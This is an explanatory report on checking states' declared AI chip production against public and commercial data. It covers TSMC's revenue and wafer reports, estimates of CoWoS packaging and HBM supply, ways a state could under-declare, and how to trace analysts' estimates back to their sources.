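# Checking declared AI chip production against public and commercial data

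## AI chip production and what a state would declare

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models in data centres. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Developers need thousands of AI chips to train a leading model, and very few companies can make them. Researchers who draft international agreements on AI therefore tend to start with the hardware, which governments can count.

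Under such an agreement, a state might have to formally declare how many AI chips, or parts for them, its plants made in a given period. Other states would want to check this production declaration before relying on it. They could send inspectors into the plants, and could also compare the declared figure with public or commercial data, such as company accounts, customs records and analysts' estimates of factory capacity.

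### From design to sale

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, is a good example because so much about it is public. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no plant to make it, so it sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. AMD, Google and Huawei also rely on foundries. There are no chips to count at the design stage, but a list of designs is useful because it establishes which products a plant should be making.

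The H100's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest foundry. Over several months, TSMC builds up the circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. Each wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, and each copy becomes a die when it is cut out. The H100's logic die, which does the calculating, covers 814 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for only about sixty. Some dies will not work, and the share that do is called the yield. An observer at the foundry could count wafers started, wafers finished and working dies.

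Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres (5 nm, 3 nm). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent. They add that most AI chips were made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm node, which probably only two or three plants supported. Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC also make advanced logic chips.

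The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other companies, namely SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. It consists of thin memory dies stacked and wired together vertically, and an H100 carries five working stacks. The relevant counts are memory wafers and finished stacks. Finished stacks are a better indicator of AI chip production because few other products need them.

Packaging combines logic and memory. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS, places the logic die and memory stacks side by side on a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC does much of this work itself, and contractors such as ASE and Amkor do some of it. After this step, the unit to count is the package. Test firms such as KYEC check that each package works. Server makers, including Foxconn, Quanta and Super Micro, fit the working packages into machines, most of which go to cloud companies and AI developers. By this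 stage there are tested chips, serial numbers, servers and invoices to count.

These counts constrain one another. Suppose, for illustration, that seven in ten H100 dies work. A wafer then gives 42 working dies, and 100,000 finished chips need about 2,400 logic wafers, 500,000 memory stacks and 100,000 packages, plus a margin for breakage. A state that made 100,000 chips but wanted to declare 80,000 would have to reduce all the other counts to match, including some held by companies in other countries.

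A declared number of chips is ambiguous unless the parties have agreed whether to count dies or packages. Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, for example, puts two large logic dies in one package.

### What the proposals ask for

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest proposal to a production declaration in the sense used here. Makers of high-performance AI chips would register their plants with an international body and report production volumes, technical specifications, sales and destinations. Inspectors would compare those reports with the plants' output logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase records from large cloud companies. The regime would first need a threshold for which chips qualify, and the paper suggests setting it with standard speed tests such as MLPerf.

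Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, provides for monitoring of chip production but does not require states to declare a total. An international technical body would coordinate the monitoring, from the fabrication of logic chips and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new chip until it was in a declared data centre. Any plant the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring became possible. The treaty's governing council, initially just the United States and China, could also cap annual production at a level that allowed for replacing old chips and modest growth.

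Under Article V of the draft, which covers existing chips, each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above a small size, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the type, quantity and location of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. In principle, an inspector could then compare the chips that left the factories with those that arrived in the data centres. Scher and colleagues leave the details of factory monitoring to an annex still to be written.

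More detail on methods comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, which makes new chips much easier to follow than the millions already sold. Their list for the production side includes:

- a registry of the key plants in the supply chain;
- chain-of-custody records as parts pass from firm to firm;
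- tracking of raw materials and major components, including the lithography machines that print the circuits;
- inspection of the fabrication plants ("fabs"), with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, to check among other things that a plant has the capacity its owner claims.

Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection as highly feasible and possible within a year. They rate tracking materials and components as moderately feasible and possible in one to three years, but doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. All these ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart describe most of them as quick, low-confidence estimates.

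Confirming a plant's capacity establishes only the most it could have produced. A plant with an honestly declared capacity of 10,000 wafers a month may have made 6,000 or 9,500. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors compare domestic production capability with declared capacity, which could reveal hidden capacity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) goes further and suggests inspections to confirm that a fab has kept to a maximum number of chips or to authorised designs, with separate surveillance for the construction of new fabs.

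No international agreement requiring a state to declare its AI chip production or open it to inspection appears to be in force as of October 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed treaty did not yet exist. National export controls are the closest existing measure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for example, proposes that inspectors visit data centres and compare the chips' serial numbers with those reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. This would check restricted chips after their sale, but not a factory's total output.

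### Three ways to declare falsely

The simplest false declaration understates the output of a publicly known plant, for example by declaring 800,000 chips when the plant makes a million. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists ways to catch this on site, including instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, monitoring of the plant's purchases of materials, and permanent monitoring at the gates of what leaves the plant. The paper treats undeclared machines inside a declared plant as a separate case, but the two look much the same to an outside analyst because in both the plant makes more chips than the state declares.

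A state might instead leave a whole plant off the list. Measuring the declared plants will not reveal the missing one. For other evidence, Baker points to satellite images of construction, the sales records of firms that supply fabs, and inspections at suspect sites. It also helps that the supply chain is narrow. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced logic chips depend on, and Scher and Thiergart judge a covert chip supply chain very difficult to build. That judgement is less secure for China, which, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

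The hardest false declaration to detect is one that gives the correct total but mislabels some of the production. A fab can make phone processors and AI chips on the same node, so a state could declare the right number of wafers but report some AI wafers as phone wafers. No check on total output would detect this. Scher and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip can do, but note that current AI chips differ in having a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Phone processors do not use HBM, so if memory makers have shipped more stacks than the declared AI chips could use, some of the wafers declared as phone wafers should be investigated.

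A state can also declare every chip correctly but name a buyer who does not have them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives an example from 2026, when prosecutors charged three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged plot to get chips into China illegally. It reports that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends checking people's credentials against names submitted in advance, examining serial-number stickers for tampering, and making sure that the equipment runs. An accurate production total does not rule out this kind of fraud, so an analyst also has to trace the chips through customs records and buyers' accounts.

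### Why outside data matter, and when they are not really outside

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes cooperative verification, in which the state under examination takes part, for instance by admitting inspectors, from unilateral verification, which relies on satellites or intelligence work and doesn't need the state's participation. Checking a declaration against public and commercial data is mostly unilateral, so an analyst can begin before any treaty exists and continue if the state turns inspectors away. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods can show the broad shape of what another state is doing, such as its investment in computing hardware, but are of limited use for learning what the computers are doing. Production volume is among the broad features that these methods are better suited to checking.

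Data from outside the government can still depend on the same source as the declaration. Suppose a ministry compiles its declaration from a chipmaker's books, and an analyst estimates the number of chips by dividing the revenue in the chipmaker's annual report by a typical price. If the company has left a fifth of its output off the books, both figures will be a fifth too low, and their agreement will show only that the company has been consistent. Similarly, three analysts may publish matching capacity estimates because all three got their figure from one briefing by the manufacturer.

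A useful test of a source is to ask who else would have had to lie for it to match a false declaration. For a buyer's accounts, a machine supplier's sales or an importing country's customs records, that would be someone with different interests, usually under a different government. Company reports still have some value because auditors check a listed company's accounts, and investors and regulators can punish false ones, a risk that a false line in a government declaration may not carry. But company reports should not count as independent confirmation when the declaration is based on the same books.

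### How to read the estimates

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many chips an AI chip plant makes, so a careful analyst gives a range. A 90% interval is a range that the analyst believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Suppose an analyst estimates that a country made 1,000,000 AI chips in a year, with a 90% interval from 800,000 to 1,250,000. If the state declares 900,000, the estimate gives no reason to doubt it. If the state declares 600,000, either the declaration or the estimate is probably wrong. Even a good analyst's 90% intervals should miss the true value one time in ten, and an overconfident analyst's will miss more often.

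A wider interval lets a state hide more chips. In this example, the state could leave out 100,000 chips and its declared total would still be well inside the range. Baker assumed, in a calculation of inspection costs, that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year.

Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a newer chip that managed 2,500 trillion would count as roughly two and a half. If a state's plants made 1,000,000 H100s one year and 600,000 of the newer chips the next, the state would report a 40 per cent fall in chips, even though the computing power it produced had risen by about half.

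The H100-equivalent leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how useful a chip is for AI, though Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed. Converting a chip count to H100-equivalents also requires knowing which models were made. An analyst who has a good count of packages but is unsure which model was inside them will have a fairly narrow interval for the number of chips and a much wider one for H100-equivalents.

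## Estimating wafer output from TSMC's reports

As a listed company, TSMC has to publish accounts, but it does not publish how many AI chips it makes or how many wafers it makes on each node. An analyst can estimate the number of wafers by dividing the revenue from a node by the price of a wafer. The estimate is probably right to within 10 or 20 per cent for all the wafers on a node, but it is little help in working out how many of them became AI chips.

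The estimate uses TSMC's own figures, so it cannot independently check a declaration based on TSMC's books. An analyst can, however, compare the estimate with estimates of packages, memory and finished chips that rely on other companies' figures.

### What TSMC publishes

TSMC publishes its total revenue every month. For example, TSMC (2026) announced on 10 September that its August revenue was NT$514.81 billion (New Taiwan dollars). The monthly reports do not break revenue down by node, customer or product.

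Every quarter TSMC adds:

- the number of wafers shipped, for all nodes together, expressed as 12-inch (300 mm) wafers;
- the share of wafer revenue from each node;
- the share of total revenue from each "platform", such as smartphones or high-performance computing (HPC);
- the share of total revenue from each region;
- inventory and capital spending.

The latest quarterly figures come from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, published in Chinese translation in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). In the third quarter, 2 nm chips brought in 8 per cent of wafer revenue, 3 nm chips 33 per cent and 5 nm chips 28 per cent. High-performance computing accounted for 68 per cent of total revenue and smartphones for 21 per cent. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in the quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

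The HPC share of TSMC's revenue is much too broad to be a measure of AI chips. HPC also covers processors for laptops, desktop computers, games consoles and ordinary servers, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*. In 2025, HPC was 58 per cent of TSMC's revenue, while AI accelerators were less than 20 per cent.

The regional shares do not help either, because TSMC assigns revenue by where the customer is based, not where it made the wafer. A declaration covers only one state's plants. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said its first fab in Arizona had been in high-volume production since late 2024. An analyst testing a declaration by Taiwan would have to subtract Arizona's wafers from the company total, and would need another source for the number of wafers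 made there.

Inventory shows whether TSMC is shipping wafers as fast as it makes them. TSMC reported 74 days of inventory at the end of 2025, 87 in the second quarter of 2026 and 82 in the third. It attributed the rise mainly to the start of 2 nm production. If inventory is growing, a truthful declaration of wafers produced will be higher than an estimate based on wafers shipped, but an analyst cannot tell from days of inventory how many wafers are in stock or on which node.

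Capital spending, which was $13.8 billion in the third quarter, is more useful for judging future capacity than for judging current output. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, of which 70 to 80 per cent is for advanced nodes.

TSMC's annual report also gives the revenue shares of its largest customers, without naming them, and each January the company states roughly what share of the previous year's revenue came from AI accelerators.

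### From revenue to wafers

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which accompanies the research institute's dataset on AI chip components, converts TSMC's revenue into wafer counts for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $10.08 billion from 5 nm wafers. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so Epoch AI estimates a price of $17,500 per wafer, with a 90% chance that the true price is between $16,000 and $19,000. Dividing the revenue by the estimated price gives 576,000 wafers.

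| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer revenue | $10.08bn | $8.01bn |
| Wafers at the low price | 630,000 (at $16,000) | 471,000 (at $17,000) |
| Wafers at the middle price | 576,000 (at $17,500) | 400,000 (at $20,000) |
| Wafers at the high price | 531,000 (at $19,000) | 364,000 (at $22,000) |

Uncertainty about price alone means the true number of 5 nm wafers could be 8 or 9 per cent higher or lower than the middle estimate. For 3 nm wafers, it could be 9 per cent lower or 18 per cent higher.

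TSMC reports each node's share of *wafer* revenue, which excludes other income such as packaging and testing. Epoch AI's figures imply that wafers brought in about $28.8 billion, or 85 per cent, of TSMC's $33.7 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* mistakenly describes the node shares for 2026 as shares of total sales. An analyst who made the same mistake for the end of 2025 would multiply $33.7 billion by 35 per cent and estimate 674,000 5 nm wafers, which is 17 per cent too many.

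Rounding adds a smaller error. TSMC rounds each share to the nearest whole per cent, so a reported 35 per cent could be anything from 34.5 to 35.5. Half a percentage point of $28.8 billion is $144 million, or about 8,200 wafers at the middle price. At 42 working dies per wafer, the yield assumed earlier for the H100, that is enough for about 345,000 chips.

The 5 nm category also covers what TSMC markets as 4 nm, including the wafers for Nvidia's B200 and B300. Epoch AI thinks a 4 nm wafer costs about $1,000 more than a 5 nm one. If every wafer had been 4 nm, at $18,500 each, the quarter's total would have been 545,000, about 5 per cent below the estimate in the table. The true mix is somewhere between all 5 nm and all 4 nm, but TSMC doesn't publish it.

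Total wafer shipments are only a weak check on these estimates. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) puts them at 3.961 million for the quarter. Epoch AI's estimate of 976,000 wafers for the two nodes would be a quarter of that total, and those nodes earned 63 per cent of wafer revenue. But an error of 50,000 in the 5 nm count would be little more than 1 per cent of all shipments, and an analyst could still make the figures agree by assuming a slightly different price for the older nodes.

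TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If wafers still brought in 85 per cent of revenue and prices had not changed, the same calculation gives shipments of about 655,000 3 nm wafers and 635,000 5 nm wafers. Both estimates are too high if prices have risen since 2025. The fall in the 5 nm share from 33 per cent to 28 per cent in one quarter does not imply a sharp drop in output, because total revenue grew by 16 per cent and 5 nm revenue hardly changed.

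### How the estimate compares with SemiAnalysis's

Epoch AI compared its 3 nm figures for 2025 with estimates from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Epoch AI's were higher in every quarter, by 4 to 13 per cent. The last column below gives the average wafer price implied by SemiAnalysis's count, calculated by dividing TSMC's 3 nm revenue by that count.

| 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI higher by | Price that would match |
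|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second quarter | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third quarter | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth quarter | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be the reason. TSMC sells several versions of its 3 nm process, and prices also depend on the complexity of the customer's product, how much the customer has committed to buy and the terms of the contract. The average price therefore changes from quarter to quarter, and Epoch AI's method overestimates the number of wafers whenever that average is above $20,000.

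This is plausible, but it may not be the whole explanation. In the first and third quarters the matching price is above $22,000, the top of Epoch AI's own range, so either the range is too low or SemiAnalysis undercounted in those quarters. Epoch AI's estimate is also higher in every quarter, so the differences do not cancel out over the year, and its annual total is about 8 per cent higher than SemiAnalysis's.

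The two outside estimates differ by 8 per cent, which is fairly close given that TSMC publishes neither prices nor wafer counts by node. The agreement is weaker evidence if SemiAnalysis also began with TSMC's reported revenue, because the comparison then tests only the assumed price.

### What TSMC counts as an AI accelerator

TSMC publishes only one figure for AI chips alone, which is their share of its annual revenue. In January 2026, Wei said that AI accelerators had accounted for a "high-teens percent" of the company's revenue in 2025. Total revenue was $122 billion, so if "high-teens" means 17 to 19 per cent, AI accelerators earned TSMC between $21 billion and $23 billion.

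TSMC has changed its definition of the AI products it reports on. In 2023 and 2024 it reported on "server AI processors", which it defined as graphics processors, AI accelerators and central processing units (CPUs) used for training and running AI models. In its January 2025 earnings call it switched to "AI accelerators", defined as AI graphics processors, custom AI chips and controllers for high-bandwidth memory, all for use in data centres. Because the new definition no longer mentions CPUs and adds memory controllers, the shares reported for 2023 and 2025 do not cover the same set of products.

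The exclusion of CPUs has started to matter more because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need a lot of ordinary processing alongside the accelerators. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described this demand for CPUs as coming "in addition to AI accelerators". Later in the call, an analyst from Morgan Stanley asked about the growth forecast for AI chips. TSMC's head of investor relations relayed the question to Wei, asking in part whether AI accelerators included this new business. Wei answered only that growth was stronger than the company had said before. In the October call, he again mentioned CPUs, and also networking chips, separately from AI accelerators. TSMC seems to still leave both out, though it has not confirmed this.

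TSMC's definition leaves out CPUs, which may be right for a production declaration, since CPUs are not AI chips in the sense used here. Its inclusion of revenue from memory controllers is more of a problem, because they are not AI chips either. A treaty would need its own definition, and an analyst would have to adjust TSMC's figure to fit it.

The analyst also cannot simply divide $21–23 billion by a wafer price, because part of the money presumably pays for packaging, and TSMC does not say how much.

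### Why AI chips barely move the totals

Epoch AI's middle estimates for the four quarters of 2025 total about 3.4 million wafers on the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes. Most of these did not become AI chips. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers that year (TSMC, 2026), and some of the largest orders for advanced wafers were for consumer devices. Apple's A19 phone processors and M5 computer processors use a 3 nm process (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC posts record quarter results*).

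As a working assumption, 10 per cent of the wafers, or about 345,000, went into AI chips. If a state left a fifth of its AI wafers out of its declaration, the missing 69,000 would reduce the total for the two nodes by 2 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in the wafer price. At 42 working dies per wafer, they would hold about 2.9 million dies the size of an H100's, well above Baker's threshold of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a serious violation.

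The conclusion does not depend much on the assumption that AI chips take 10 per cent of the wafers. Even if they took 20 per cent, leaving out a fifth of the AI chips would change the total by only 4 per cent.

Tracking TSMC's totals over time has the same problem as checking a single year, because other products also affect them. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and rose by 10 per cent in the third. TSMC has also been converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers, so 5 nm output can fall and 3 nm output can rise without any change in demand for AI chips.

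Node totals are more useful for detecting very large falsehoods. For example, if a state declared 2 million advanced wafers but the revenue implied 3.4 million, it would need to explain the difference. The totals also give an upper bound on AI chip production, which is the number of AI chips the fabs could have made if they had made nothing else.

### What monthly revenue can and cannot signal

The monthly reports are the quickest public sign of a change at TSMC, but the figures fluctuate for reasons unrelated to wafer output. According to TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026), revenue was 17.5 per cent higher than a year earlier in April 2026 and 67.9 per cent higher in June. Monthly revenue rose by only 8 per cent between April and June. The year-on-year growth rates differ so much mainly because revenue had dropped by about 25 per cent between the same months of 2025.

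Exchange rates also complicate the estimate, because TSMC reports monthly revenue in New Taiwan dollars while analysts estimate wafer prices in US dollars. For the last quarter of 2025, heise online's *Chip manufacturing* gives annual growth of 25.5 per cent in US dollars and 20.5 per cent in New Taiwan dollars. By the third quarter of 2026, the currency had moved the other way, and Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports growth of 41.2 per cent in US dollars and 50.9 per cent in New Taiwan dollars. Hardwareluxx gave the New Taiwan dollar growth rate next to revenue in US dollars, a mistake that would add almost ten percentage points of growth to an estimate. An analyst should first convert each month's revenue to US dollars at that month's average rate.

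Even in a single currency, revenue can grow much faster than output. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue in US dollars rose by 39 per cent, but it shipped only 13 per cent more wafers. Average revenue per wafer rose from about $8,500 to about $10,400. Some of that increase came from newer, more expensive nodes, as 2 nm went from almost nothing to 8 per cent of wafer revenue. Higher prices and more packaging work may account for the rest, but an analyst cannot separate the two using the published figures. The monthly reports do not include wafer shipments, so for up to three months an analyst cannot tell whether TSMC is shipping more wafers or charging more for them.

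A small false declaration would not show up in TSMC's monthly revenue. The 2,400 wafers needed for 100,000 H100s would cost about $42 million at $17,500 each, or roughly 0.3 per cent of TSMC's revenue in August 2026. Revenue rose by $1.5 billion from July to August, about 35 times the cost of those wafers.

A complete halt in AI chip production should be easier to detect, but an analyst would need to see several consecutive months of low revenue before treating them as evidence that production had stopped. If AI accelerators still earned the same share of revenue as in 2025, a halt would cut TSMC's monthly revenue by somewhat less than a fifth. Revenue fell by more than that, 21 per cent, between January and February 2026 without a halt, and in March it was back above its January level.

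## Estimating packaging and memory supply from analysts' figures

Packaging and memory are better places to look for undeclared production than advanced logic wafers, because most CoWoS packages and HBM stacks go into AI chips, while most of the wafers become processors for phones and computers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and about 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value, but only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity.

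If the declarations left out a fifth of these four companies' chips at every stage of production, the wafer total for the two nodes would be 2 per cent too low, the packaging total 17 per cent too low and the HBM total 18 per cent too low.

The exact shares depend on how the estimator matches parts to chips. In another analysis of the same year, Epoch AI estimated that the four companies accounted for over 90 per cent of both CoWoS and HBM and 12 per cent of logic wafers. That analysis compared the year's chips with packaging capacity from about two months earlier, when TSMC had less.

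TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, and memory makers do not consistently report HBM revenue separately, so outsiders have to use analysts' estimates. For 2025, these suggest about 645,000 CoWoS wafers and an HBM market of about $35 billion. The HBM figure is more reliable because it is based on company accounts and statements. The CoWoS figure comes largely from unnamed people in Taiwan's supply chain, and sources that seem independent often rely on the same people.

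### How analysts estimate CoWoS capacity

Analysts usually give CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. These are the 300 mm wafers on which TSMC joins logic dies to memory, not the logic wafers from a fab. The number of chips on each wafer depends on the chip model.

Much of the evidence comes from equipment makers. An analyst who knows how many machines TSMC has ordered, and how many wafers each can process in a month, can work out how much capacity TSMC is adding. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES cites equipment suppliers and order trends as its evidence in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024) describes a similar estimate from March 2024, when the Taiwanese financial news site MoneyDJ had heard of a new wave of equipment orders for delivery late that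 year and concluded that capacity might pass 40,000 wafers a month by December.

Equipment orders are early evidence of capacity that does not exist yet. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported that machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive and that TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders among suppliers. Makers of substrates, the small circuit boards under each package, can help in estimating current output, because TSMC and its customers need one for every package.

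Analysts also track the construction of packaging plants. In December 2024, the newspaper Commercial Times reported that one plant had received its occupancy permit and that the steel frame of another was going up. The newspaper also estimated from floor area that a third plant, in Tainan, had room for a capacity of 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. TSMC was unlikely to use the whole building for CoWoS, so this estimate was only an upper limit on the plant's CoWoS capacity.

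TSMC gives growth rates for its CoWoS capacity. In October 2024 it said that capacity would double in 2024 and again in 2025. In May 2026 it forecast average growth of more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, as TrendForce reported. Growth of 80 per cent a year for five years multiplies capacity by about 19, but an analyst needs a reliable figure for 2022 to convert that into a number of wafers.

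Banks combine these kinds of evidence. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at the end of 2026 from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000–130,000, according to Tiger Brokers' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. The bank cited its latest "industry survey" and reasoned that TSMC would need more packaging because it was adding 20,000 wafers a month of 3 nm capacity. UBS revised its own forecast after a conference it held for companies in Taiwan.

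Press reports of analysts' forecasts seldom explain the method in much detail, which makes disagreements hard to resolve. JP Morgan put the number of CoWoS wafers used by Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, at 96,000 for 2025, while Epoch AI put the number for the TPUs at 81,000. Epoch AI could not tell which assumptions caused the difference because JP Morgan's method is not public. The bank may also have included chips that Broadcom makes for other customers.

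### Who pays for the estimates

TrendForce, Counterpoint, SemiAnalysis and the research arm of DIGITIMES sell reports and data to subscribers, including chip companies and investors. These subscribers want accurate figures, but usually to decide what to buy or how much to build, so they have less need than a treaty inspector to know whether a figure is wrong by 10 per cent or who first supplied it.

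Banks produce research for clients who trade shares. UBS published its higher CoWoS forecast together with "buy" ratings on 11 Taiwanese companies, according to 聯合新聞網's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠*. These included TSMC, the packaging contractor ASE and several equipment makers. MoneyDJ also listed one of these equipment makers, GPTC, as a key CoWoS supplier in its coverage of TSMC's expansion. Equipment makers know a lot about capacity, but their shares tend to rise on news that TSMC is expanding.

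The estimates may still be accurate, since an analyst who exaggerates every year will lose customers. But commercial pressure could push several estimates in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove that error.

### Tracing one estimate to its source

By one widely repeated estimate, TSMC could process 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024. Epoch AI uses this estimate and cites SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. The cited page, *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, is a forum post in which SemiWiki's founder, Nenni, pasted an article from the newsletter SEMI Vision. The newsletter's own site, tspasemiconductor, lists an article with the same headline.

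The pasted article does not give a source for the figure, but its details about the plants, including the date of the permit, the steel frame and the floor area in Tainan, closely match those in the Commercial Times report. The newsletter probably used that report or the same source material. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) summarised the Commercial Times report on 13 December. Commercial Times attributed its capacity figures to "institutional investors", which in Taiwanese newspapers usually means fund managers and brokers' analysts.

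The exact range had appeared in October 2024, in a MoneyDJ report summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). MoneyDJ cited unnamed people in the supply chain. Its March report had mentioned "market estimates" of 35,000, so part of the range dates back at least to then.

| Publication | Capacity at the end of 2024 (wafers a month) | Attributed to |
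|---|---|---|
| MoneyDJ, March 2024 | Possibly over 40,000, against market estimates of 35,000 | Unnamed sources on equipment orders |
| MoneyDJ, October 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Supply-chain sources |
| TechSpot | 35,000–40,000 | TSMC |
| Commercial Times, December 2024 | 35,000 | Institutional investors |
| SEMI Vision, pasted by Nenni | 35,000–40,000 | No source |
| Epoch AI | 35,000–40,000 | SemiWiki |

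The estimate of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers traces back to MoneyDJ's unnamed sources. TechSpot, an American technology site, attributed it to TSMC, writing that "the company expects" to reach that range, although TSMC had announced only that capacity would double.

The estimate for the end of 2025 has a similar history. SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) repeated SEMI Vision's range of 65,000 to 75,000 and credited "industry insights". TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) attributed its figure of 75,000 to "industry sources" in the newspaper Economic Daily News. TrendForce's news service works separately from its researchers, so a reader who cites "TrendForce" for that number may be citing a newspaper's unnamed sources. Futu's *机构:预计2025年台积电CoWoS月产能达7.5万片,较去年翻倍增长* carried the same figure and attributed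 it to research institutions.

Translation can also make one source look like two. TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026) credits "Taiwan Electronic Times", a literal translation of DIGITIMES's Chinese name.

Averaging analysts' estimates improves accuracy only if their errors are independent. The average of three independent estimates, each typically wrong by 15 per cent, will typically be wrong by about 9 per cent, but if all three repeat one report, the average will be no more accurate than that report. One of Epoch AI's own checks has the same problem. Epoch AI finds that its figures for AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS are close to SemiWiki's, but SemiWiki's shares come from the same forum post as Epoch AI's capacity figures.

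### From a monthly rate to a yearly total

A production declaration would cover a period, such as a year, but most capacity estimates give the monthly rate at the end of that period. Epoch AI assumes that capacity grew linearly from one year-end to the next. On that assumption, total capacity for 2025 is the average of the monthly rates at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, multiplied by 12.

| | Low | Middle | High |
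|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rate, end of 2024 | 35,000 | 37,500 | 40,000 |
| Monthly rate, end of 2025 | 65,000 | 70,000 | 75,000 |
| Average monthly rate in 2025 | 50,000 | 53,750 | 57,500 |
| Total for 2025 | 600,000 | 645,000 | 690,000 |

A common mistake is to multiply the year-end monthly rate by 12. For 2025 this gives 840,000 wafers, which is 30 per cent too many. If capacity is *g* times as high at the end of the year as at the start, the result is 2*g*/(1 + *g*) times the correct total, which is a third too high when capacity doubles. In 2024, when capacity rose from about 14,500 to 37,500 wafers a month, this method would have given 450,000 wafers instead of 312,000, an error of 44 per cent.

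The straight line is also a guess, because new machines arrive in batches and the total depends on when they start work. The total would have been about 743,000 wafers if all the capacity added in 2025 had started on 1 April, and about 548,000 if it had all started on 1 October. These are extreme cases, but each is 15 per cent away from the middle estimate, about twice as far as the low and high figures in the table.

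The figures for the end of 2025 were forecasts when published. SEMI Vision marked its range as an estimate for the coming year, and Economic Daily News published its figure of 75,000 at the start of January 2025. An analyst testing a declaration for 2025 should look for an estimate made after the year ended.

Another research firm, IDC (2024), gave totals of 330,000 wafers for 2024 and 660,000 for 2025, both within 6 per cent of the interpolated totals. But the 2025 figure was a forecast, and it is exactly twice the 2024 figure, which suggests that IDC may have started from TSMC's statement that capacity would double.

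TSMC's statement fits the estimates only if it referred to yearly totals, which rise from 312,000 to 645,000 wafers, very close to double. If it meant that the year-end rate would double twice, the rate would have grown from 14,500 wafers a month to 29,000 and then 58,000, and the total for 2025 would have been 522,000 rather than the estimated 645,000.

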